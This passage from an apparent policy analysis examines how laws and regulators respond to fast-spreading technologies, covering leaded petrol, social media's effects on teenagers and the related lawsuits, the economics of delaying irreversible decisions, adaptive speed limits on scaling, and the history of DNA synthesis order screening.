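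Lead was much harder to trace. Refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and exhaust spread the lead through the air. Lead can damage a child's brain without causing obvious illness. A blood test shows how much lead a child has absorbed but not which car or refinery it came from, and old paint and water pipes add to the total, so no court could have matched the injured children with the drivers or companies responsible.

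As with workplace dust, an agency could act at the source, by limiting the lead that a fairly small number of refineries added to petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to do so in the 1970s, and average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters by about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles completely in 1996. The damage to children who had already absorbed lead was permanent, but governments could remove the cause. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The United States took half a century to act even though refinery workers had died of lead poisoning in 1924. Much of the delay came from relying on reassuring research that the industry had paid for, so it was due more to neglect than to an inability to regulate.

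Carbon dioxide is even harder to regulate. Scientists can show that total emissions warm the planet, but nobody can link a particular flood to a particular driver. Some of the gas also stays in the atmosphere for many centuries, so governments have to rely on laws that reduce emissions in advance, such as fuel-economy standards and fuel taxes. Legislatures have had decades to pass these laws. But each country controls only its own emissions, and today's voters pay a fuel tax while most of the benefit goes to people who live abroad or have not yet been born.

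## How fast is too fast for the law, and what does social media show?

Cars spread over half a century, but Facebook reached a billion users less than nine years after it opened at a single college. Whether the law can deal with the harms of a technology that grows that fast also depends on how soon somebody can show the harm, how long a rule takes to make, and how hard the technology is to change by then.

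### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government could change a new technology cheaply but does not yet know enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, people and firms already depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1920s, for example, refiners could have chosen another additive instead of lead for petrol, but by the time researchers had measured what small amounts of lead do to children, carmakers were designing engines that needed leaded fuel.

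The legal scholar Gary Marchant named a related difficulty the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He argues that law falls behind because legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that technology would stay roughly the same, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. Passing laws overnight would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because legislators still would not know what to forbid.

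The two ideas combine into a test. Let *D* be the time from the first harm to entrenchment, the point at which so many people depend on the technology that changing it becomes very costly. Let *E* be the time needed to gather convincing evidence, *L* the time to make a rule and *F* the time to enforce it. An institution acts in time if

*E* + *L* + *F* < *D*

Institutions differ in how quickly they can act, and an agency that already has the necessary powers may only need to issue an order. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash.

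Regulating a technology after the deadline is harder, but not always impossible. Americans already depended on cars in 1966, and Congress was still able to require safer ones.

### How long does a rule take?

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 federal rules in a 2009 report. They took about four years on average from the start of work to the final text, and the slowest took nearly fourteen. In 2012 the office found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken longer, averaging more than seven years.

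Legal scholars disagree about whether lawsuits slow rulemaking. Many believe that rulemaking has "ossified" because agencies, fearing that a judge will strike down a rule over some detail, spend years preparing for every possible objection or stop making rules. Richard Pierce wrote in 1988 that the car safety agency had almost completely abandoned rulemaking. Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, told a Senate committee that the evidence does not support this view. He cited Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's statistical analysis of federal rules from 1983 to 2006, which found that agencies facing a lot of litigation produced rules somewhat faster than others. The Code of Federal Regulations also doubled in length between 1976 and 2002, and the car agency's part of it grew even more.

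Pierce replied in 2012 to a later study by the Yackees, arguing that most rules are minor and attract little opposition, so an average is a poor guide to the few important ones that companies fight. This is a good point, and any such average also leaves out rules that an agency never dared to begin. Page counts have a similar defect, since a long code may consist of old rules and small amendments. The Yackees have probably shown that rulemaking in general has not stalled. But the slow cases are the relevant ones for a new and contested technology, so four years is an optimistic value for *L*.

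### Adoption and access

*D* also varies with the kind of harm. Organisations usually adopt a new technology slowly because they have to reorganise their work to benefit from it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around production lines, and the economist Paul David found that this took about forty years from the opening of Edison's first power station. Regulators and cautious managers slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. Accidents and side effects that depend on adoption by organisations therefore build up over decades, which gives institutions time to respond.

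Attackers have no factory to rebuild and can use a new capability as soon as they have access to it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later, criminals used it in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had been slow to install it, which left hospitals easier to attack. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. For deliberate misuse, *D* can be weeks from the day a capability becomes available.

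Use of social media grew almost as fast as access to it. People could join for free in a few minutes, without approval from an employer or a regulator, so even its unintended effects quickly reached a very large population.

### The danger of hurrying

*Law Proofing the Future* warns against legislating earlier to keep up with technology. It describes a cycle, repeated from Gutenberg's press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. Legislators who act early have to guess how the technology will develop, and a wrong guess may lock in an early design. Large companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, so a law intended to restrain them may instead protect them from competitors. The article treats ossification as another reason for restraint, since a mistaken rule that agencies struggle to revise may last for decades. It favors having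 judges extend older law to new cases one at a time.

That advice works only if people can go to court. For most of social media's history, an early internet law stopped many Americans from doing so.

### Three billion users

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory message that a user had posted, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress feared that the ruling would lead companies to stop moderating, and within a year it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. Courts soon read the provision broadly, and a law written for message boards came to protect companies that did not exist when it passed and whose software chose what each user saw.

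| Year | Spread | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | No large social network exists | Section 230 protects online services |
| 1998 | | Congress restricts the collection of data from children under 13 |
| 2004 | Facebook opens and reaches 1 million users | |
| 2008 | Facebook has 100 million users | |
| 2012 | Facebook has 1 billion | US regulators finalise a privacy settlement with Facebook |
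| 2017 | Facebook has 2 billion | Germany requires networks to remove illegal posts quickly |
| 2021 | TikTok has 1 billion | A US appeals court allows a lawsuit over the design of Snapchat |
| 2022 | | The European Union adopts the Digital Services Act |
| 2023 | Facebook has 3 billion | The UK passes the Online Safety Act; US states sue Meta |
| 2024 | | Australia sets a minimum age of 16 |
| 2025 | | British duties to protect children and Australia's age limit take effect |
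| 2026 | | US juries find against Meta and YouTube |

The European law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children and to mental health. The British law requires services to keep children away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Both took years. The British government published its plans in April 2019, Parliament passed the act in October 2023, and the main duties towards children applied from July 2025, more than six years later than the plans.

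Australia moved much faster. Its parliament passed its minimum age law for social media in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and gave companies a year to prepare.

### Does social media damage mental health?

The lawsuits and most of the recent laws rest on the claim that social media harms young people's mental health. Rates of depression and anxiety among teenagers rose in many countries after about 2012, but much else changed in those years, and unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Researchers therefore looked for cases where something other than the user's mood determined who had access.

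Facebook opened to American colleges in batches between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The number of students reporting depression so severe that they had trouble functioning rose by about 7 percent. The researchers estimated that the overall effect was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and they found signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

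A recession or a change in national mood would have affected both groups of colleges, so the comparison rules out many other explanations. It assumes that mental health at the two groups would have followed the same course without Facebook, which may not hold because Facebook went to selective colleges first. The Facebook of 2005 was also a website that students visited on a computer, with no phone app or endless feed of videos.

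For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found about 1,700 adult Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so before the 2018 American elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the rest. They also became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. Another experiment by Allcott and others, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, with the Instagram effect coming mainly from women aged 18 to 24.

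Sceptics have substantial evidence too. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues answered in 2022 that this figure combines television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link between social media and poor mental health among girls is considerably stronger. Both analyses are correlational, so neither can show causation. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's growth in 72 countries with measures of wellbeing and found no sign that Facebook had done widespread psychological harm. That year a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media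 changes adolescents' health across the population.

People who dispute the claim that social media causes harm often cite Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments. He found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and concluded that the experiments do not support the claim. But Allcott's team found almost exactly the same effect in 2020. The two sides disagree less about the size of the average effect than about whether it is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

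An effect of 0.09 standard deviations could matter a good deal. Suppose mental health follows a bell curve and the worst-off 5 percent of teenagers are seriously ill. If social media moved every teenager down by that much, about 6 percent would fall below the same line, or 10,000 more in every million. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the effect is the same for everyone. It may be concentrated in a vulnerable minority, as the result for young women on Instagram suggests, in which case the average would understate the harm to them.

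Paying individuals to leave also cannot show what would happen if all their friends left too. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). A typical student wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at the college to give it up together. In other words, many people use the app mainly because others do. Collingridge would have recognised this as a form of entrenchment, and a lawsuit by a single user can do little about it.

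Social media probably makes mental health slightly worse on average and much worse for some people. But most of the experiments recruited adults, and the lawsuits concern children, for whom the evidence is weaker.

### The American trials

Lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The filter was Snap's own product rather than another user's post. Plaintiffs have made a similar argument in thousands of later claims about autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a user never reaches the end.

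The first addiction claim to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. Meta then appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

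The second Los Angeles case was settled before a jury could decide it. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled before the trial got fully under way, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. The two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. Blame would have been hard to assign, because a jury would have had to separate the effects of several apps from one another and from everything else in the plaintiffs' childhoods.

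Claims by governments have led to much larger sums, and they do not depend on one child's medical history. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for the treatment of young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Later that month, during a trial in California, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every American state. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the case to newspaper reports in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. The states sued in 2023, and the agreement, which still needed a court's approval, came five years after the first public evidence.

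In its settlement over teenagers' use of social media, Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to limit their daily and night-time use, hide "like" counts by default and check users' ages. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, point out that the terms do not restrict infinite scroll and that an independent auditor can make only non-binding recommendations. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and the remaining $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. Spread over ten years, the guaranteed amount is around 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, so the changes to the apps may do more than the money to protect teenagers.

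This condition makes sense because teenagers could otherwise move to an app with no limits. It also fits the warning in *Law Proofing the Future* that large companies will shape the rules meant for them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor whom Bansal and Hendrix quote, thinks Meta is trying to push the whole industry towards strict age checks. A company with Meta's resources can afford such checks more easily than a new competitor.

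Privacy claims have been slower. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies concerned its response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal broke in March 2018, more than eight years before the verdict. A judge then imposed a $25 billion penalty, which Meta said it would appeal.

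### Australia's minimum age

Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. It does not punish children or parents, but it denies accounts to children who had done nothing wrong and, in many cases, had suffered no harm. It therefore has one feature of an extraordinary intervention, even though parliament passed it in the normal way.

By mid-December 2025, companies had closed 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), a release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The regulator's survey of families, reported in *Early days, early insights* (2026), was less encouraging. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent just before the law took effect to 42.1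 percent three months later.

Australia has roughly two million children of that age, so the drop means about 200,000 fewer children had an account. The 4.7 million closed accounts far exceed that number, which suggests that many were duplicates or unused, or that their owners soon opened new ones.

Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Some had given a false age, but few needed more elaborate workarounds. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that the regulator found serious failures at five major platforms. In June the government announced it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and give the regulator stronger powers to demand documents, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media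 age ban* (2026).

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This doesn't show that the law has failed or that social media is harmless, because the number of children with accounts had fallen by only a fifth. The survey also had no comparison group, and it compared answers from the end of one school year with answers from the start of the next. Two other changes are more informative. The share of children who thought that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, which might in time weaken the collective trap that Bursztyn's team described. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent, so the law may have moved some use out of parents' sight.

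The law also faces a constitutional challenge, which the High Court heard in November 2026. Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026) reports that Reddit and an advocacy group argue the law violates protected speech, while the government calls it a modest measure to reduce harm. Legislating in a week postponed the work of enforcement and litigation until after the vote.

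### Why did the law take so long?

The speed test roughly shows how much of the delay came from speed. If the first harm came in 2004 and entrenchment in 2012, when Facebook had a billion users, *D* is eight years. Braghieri's team used survey data that ended in 2008, so a determined government could have had similar evidence after about four years. An agency that already had the right powers and took the average four years to make a rule would have finished in 2012, just about in time. A legislature working at the British pace would have needed more than six years, and its rules would have applied from 2014, two years late.

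Britain's duties towards children began in 2025, thirteen years after the deadline. On these assumptions, speed accounts for about two of those years. The estimate is crude, and it may be unfair to the legislators because social media kept changing. Evidence about a college website in 2005 would have been of little use in judging Instagram on a phone in 2014 or TikTok in 2021. With each new version, researchers had to gather some of the evidence again.

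Section 230 explains much of the delay in American courts, where lawsuits over design made little progress until 2021, but it cannot explain why Europe was slow. European law also protected platforms, but only until they knew about illegal content, and it did not prevent legislatures from writing new rules.

Disagreement over whether social media caused the harms slowed everyone's response. The companies had the best data on what their users saw and did, but published little of it. Even this delay was partly a choice, because regulators could have demanded access to the data much earlier, as the European Union eventually did for outside researchers.

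Lack of political will explains much of the rest of the delay. In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House of Representatives let the bill expire without a vote. Australia passed its law in a week, based on the same disputed evidence. Legislatures could therefore have acted years earlier, though they might not have acted well.

The scores below are for damage to teenagers' mental health. Misuse of personal data and the spread of false news would need separate scores.

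| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Medium | An agency with the right powers could have acted in time, but a legislature probably could not |
| Irreversibility | Medium | Some young people have suffered permanent harm, but companies can change or withdraw the features |
| Attribution | Medium | Juries can link a company's design to one person's illness, at great expense and with much uncertainty |
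| Agency | Medium | Software chooses what each user sees, in pursuit of goals that the company sets and can change |

Social media scores medium on every criterion, which means that ordinary institutions handle its harms late and badly but can still handle them. They can do so largely because Meta runs its own servers. Once it loses in court or to a regulator, the company can change the app for every teenager in a country within days, whereas a new car safety standard takes decades to reach every car on the road. The Shadow Brokers' hacking tool spread even faster than Facebook, and no company could change or withdraw the copies after its release.

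## When does waiting for evidence become too costly?

If a government expects a technology's harm to be irreversible, it may prefer to hold the technology back until it has better evidence. But people go without the benefits during the delay, and the delay helps only if the evidence arrives in that time.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

**Lasting injury.** The victim's loss is permanent, but somebody can still remove the cause, as governments did with lead in petrol.

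Waiting for evidence is more dangerous when the cause of harm can copy itself. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred cane toads to eat the beetles in Queensland's sugar cane, and released their young. Many millions of toads now live across northern Australia, where their poison kills native predators. Releasing half as many would have made little difference, because the toads bred. An engineered pathogen could also multiply and spread, but much faster. People can occasionally reverse such a spread. Vaccination ended smallpox in the 1970s, but the disease had already killed around 300 million people that century.

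**Nobody can recall information once it has spread.** A hacking tool does not copy itself, but anyone who has it can make another copy at almost no cost. The same is true of an AI model's published parameters. Such information may still become less dangerous. For example, once an organisation had installed Microsoft's fix, the Shadow Brokers' tool no longer worked on its computers.

**Dependence.** The more people organise their lives around a technology, the harder it is for them to stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning. Officials become attached to their projects too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, cites the American judge Stephen Breyer, who argued that governments seldom tear down what they have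 built, and that courts should therefore often stop a project until officials have studied its environmental effects.

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and asks how much it would cost to reverse a change. A forest can grow back, for example, but at great expense and over a long time. On the scale used for the four criteria, irreversibility is medium for lasting injury to individuals and usually high for causes of harm that copy themselves and for information that nobody can take back. For dependence, it can be medium or high, depending on how much it would cost to end the dependence.

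### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers explained how irreversibility should affect a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Preserving a forest this year leaves officials free to fell or preserve it next year, but felling it removes that choice. Henry proved that officials who treat the average expected outcome as certain will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists use the term option value, or quasi-option value, for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

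Suppose a government could allow a new technology this year or next. With probability 0.9 the technology is safe and yields benefits of 10 a year. Otherwise it does 100 of permanent damage, whichever year people start using it. Over the two years, deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose the government waits, and a year of testing shows whether the technology is safe. It will allow only a safe technology, so waiting is worth

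0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up the first year's expected benefit of 9 but avoids expected damage of 10, so it is better by 1. If someone could stop the harm at a total loss of 50, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13, while waiting would still be worth 9. Being able to stop the harm therefore reverses the decision, even though the technology is just as useful and just as likely to be dangerous.

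Economists have measured the value of the chance to learn in two ways. An official who ignored that chance would see no point in waiting, because allowing an untested technology next year is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is worse than never allowing it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure how much learning adds to the value of holding back this year. Here it adds 9, because holding back is worth 9 with learning and 0 without. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures the gain over the best decision available without learning, which is 9 − 8 = 1. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the first measure is equivalent to the one used in finance. But economists calculate the finance measure in the same way as the OECD's, so in this example it differs from the first. The smaller figure is more useful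 to a government, because it is the most the government should pay for the chance to wait and find out.

The example allows only two choices, all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility is a reason to hold back in more kinds of problems than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly dislike consumption that varies from year to year.

Few studies have measured option value. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, option value mattered far more. The cost of having to commit at once, without a year to learn more, came to over three-quarters of the average amount people would pay. The survey was small, and neither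 result is strong evidence about a new technology.

### Precaution has permanent costs too

Sunstein's main objection to precaution is that both acting and waiting often cause irreversible losses. If a safe technology is delayed by a year, people permanently lose a year of its benefits. If the technology is a medicine, some patients will die before the government allows it. Cutting greenhouse gases may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks of their own, and the country can't recover the money it spends on the cuts even if warming turns out to be mild. A rule that simply forbids irreversible harm could therefore forbid both acting and doing nothing.

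He also points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it does not require special precautions.

Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls it sensible to say that a lack of decisive evidence should not prevent regulation. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing an irreversible harm later, and taking separate precautions against catastrophes. He answers his own objection by comparing the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

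In the example, with a 10 percent chance of danger, waiting is better only if the permanent damage exceeds 90. Damage of 80 would not justify the delay, because deploying now would be worth 10. With damage of 100, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is more than about 9.1 percent. Damage of 1,000 would justify waiting even at a 1 percent chance.

Few regulators could tell a 9 percent risk from a 10 percent risk, especially for a technology that nobody has used. The calculation is therefore unreliable in close cases, but regulators can still use it to decide extreme ones. If the damage could be a hundred times the yearly benefit, a regulator does not need a precise probability to see that a year's delay is worthwhile.

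Sunstein adds that some losses have no substitute. People who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as lost money. They still make trade-offs, since nobody would pay an unlimited amount to save every species, but a single figure for damage does not show what kind of loss it is.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Delay has no option value if nobody learns anything during it. In the example, after a year without tests the government would still have to choose between an untested technology and none at all, so waiting is worth 0, while deploying now is worth 8. The government should therefore decide immediately. Since the expected benefit over two years is 18, it should deploy the technology if the damage would be less than 180 and refuse otherwise.

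Weak tests may not justify a delay either. Suppose the tests never flag a safe technology as dangerous but catch only 80 percent of dangerous ones. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 7, which is less than 8. The tests would have to catch more than 90 percent for waiting to be better.

Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it. The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised this problem for Arrow and Fisher's theory in 1984, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted that it strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for instance, has to drill a few wells to find out how much oil lies under the sea. But Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions could be answered without development, just as biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. They added that even when development is needed, a little may be enough.

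Suppose the government first allows the technology to a tenth of its users. A safe technology yields a benefit of 1 in the first year and 10 in the second. If damage is proportional to use, a dangerous one does damage of 10 before the government stops its spread. With a 90% chance that the technology is safe, the trial is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9. But if the cause of the damage copies itself, a trial on a tenth of users does the full damage of 100, and the trial's value falls to −0.1.

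| How people learn of the danger | Damage from a small trial | Deploy fully now | Try it on a tenth first | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tests or from use | In proportion to use | 8 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Only from use | In proportion to use | 8 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Only from use | The full amount | 8 | −0.1 | 0 |

Gradual release therefore works well when a technology's side effects are unknown, but poorly when the cause of harm can copy itself. It can also produce better evidence, as Facebook's college-by-college launch did for Braghieri's team.

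The safest way to learn about something that copies itself is to experiment where it cannot escape. Putting cane toads in an enclosure with sugar cane would probably have shown that the toads could seldom reach the beetles, which feed high on the plants.

### How fast should a technology spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman extend the argument from one decision to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, and each industry chooses when to switch. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

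The paper illustrates this with a technology that has a 20 percent initial chance of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Under the paper's formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40. If disaster struck, half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

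Faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly here because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. This holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

These timetables are not forecasts. The model discounts future output at 4 percent a year, and recommended adoption falls towards zero as the technology's growth rate approaches that figure, so the 60-year result comes from a case close to the limit. The model also assumes that society learns equally fast whether one industry or every industry uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early trials might be worthwhile if using the technology teaches people how to avoid harm. If every industry could switch back, their model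 would give no reason to wait once the new technology was more productive.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by doing, which means scaling a technology up and seeing what happens, and learning by waiting, which means gaining information as time passes. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it gains more from success than society does or bears less of the harm. In the earlier example, a firm that would go bankrupt after paying 20 of the 100 in damage would value deploying now at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16. It would not wait, even though society would prefer that it did.

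Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator bases the cap on how quickly it would expand the technology if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. In their example, if a year of tests would reveal the danger, the cap for the first year is zero. If only a trial on at least a tenth of users would reveal it, and damage is proportional to use, the cap is a tenth of users.

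Their first theorem shows that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. If the firm has learned something worrying, it may choose to stay below the cap. Society benefits whenever it does, because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is.

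The second theorem states that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A regulator could, for example, set the same cap and also pay the firm to grow to it. It would later do better to remove the payments, because without them a firm with bad news would stop sooner.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The technology must be either good or bad, so that more of it is always better or always worse. The theorems don't cover a product that is useful on a small scale but harmful on a large one, or a firm that profits from the harm itself, as a social media company might from disinformation. If firms can scale back, a strict cap may give up benefits for little protection. A policy chosen for its worst-case guarantee may also be far from the best on average.

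The cap can account for time spent preparing defences as well as learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by the time they wrote and scaling had taught people a great deal. That outcome is evidence for learning by doing, but it does not prove that the risk was worth taking.

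The model's most demanding assumption may be that the firm faces an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap. A regulator can come close to enforcing a cap this strictly when a company runs the technology on its own servers, because inspectors can check the number of users and order the company to stop adding more. But it cannot cap the number of copies of a published file or the number of people a virus infects, so any limit has to apply before the first release.

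## Can DNA synthesis be kept safe by screening orders?

Companies that make DNA to order can help stop an engineered virus before it is released, because anyone building one from its genetic sequence usually needs their products. The harm considered here is a deliberate epidemic caused by a pathogen made from synthetic DNA. Governments have had to write rules for this harm without any known case of it.

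### What synthesis companies sell

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written as the letters A, C, G and T. A scientist sends a supplier a sequence, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use short pieces in diagnostic tests and longer ones as whole genes. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the world market at about $6 billion in 2026. The main buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories.

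Made-to-order DNA lets a vaccine developer start work on a new virus as soon as its genome is published, without waiting for a sample. It might also let an attacker make a virus without a sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates this concern to 2002, when scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. One of them said he meant it as a warning. In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. The smallpox virus itself now officially exists in only two laboratories.

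Some biologists think the danger is exaggerated. Making a working pathogen takes practical skill that nobody can learn from a sequence, though AI models may be lowering that barrier. An attacker might also obtain a pathogen without buying DNA. Both points limit what controlling DNA sales can achieve.

Suppliers screen orders with two checks. They check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. They also use software to compare the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order, and the supplier may ask for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

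Many matches come from legitimate orders, such as those from vaccine researchers who need parts of a virus. Experts have to review these matches, and their time has not become cheaper as DNA has, so suppliers complain that screening takes up a growing share of their costs. Customers also want to keep their designs secret. SecureDNA, a free service that began at MIT, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This protects customers' designs and stops anyone from using the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

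### From voluntary checks to a national policy

A few companies were screening orders by the early 2000s, before any government asked them to. In 2004, Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime carrying 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus to include any virus that shared more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. That arguably included the much milder virus in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared committing a felony by accident.

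In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a small piece of smallpox DNA by post. That December a US federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that met them. Government agencies chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could revise it easily and would not need to set up a regulator. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US health department issued its guidance in 2010 and did not finish revising it until 2023.

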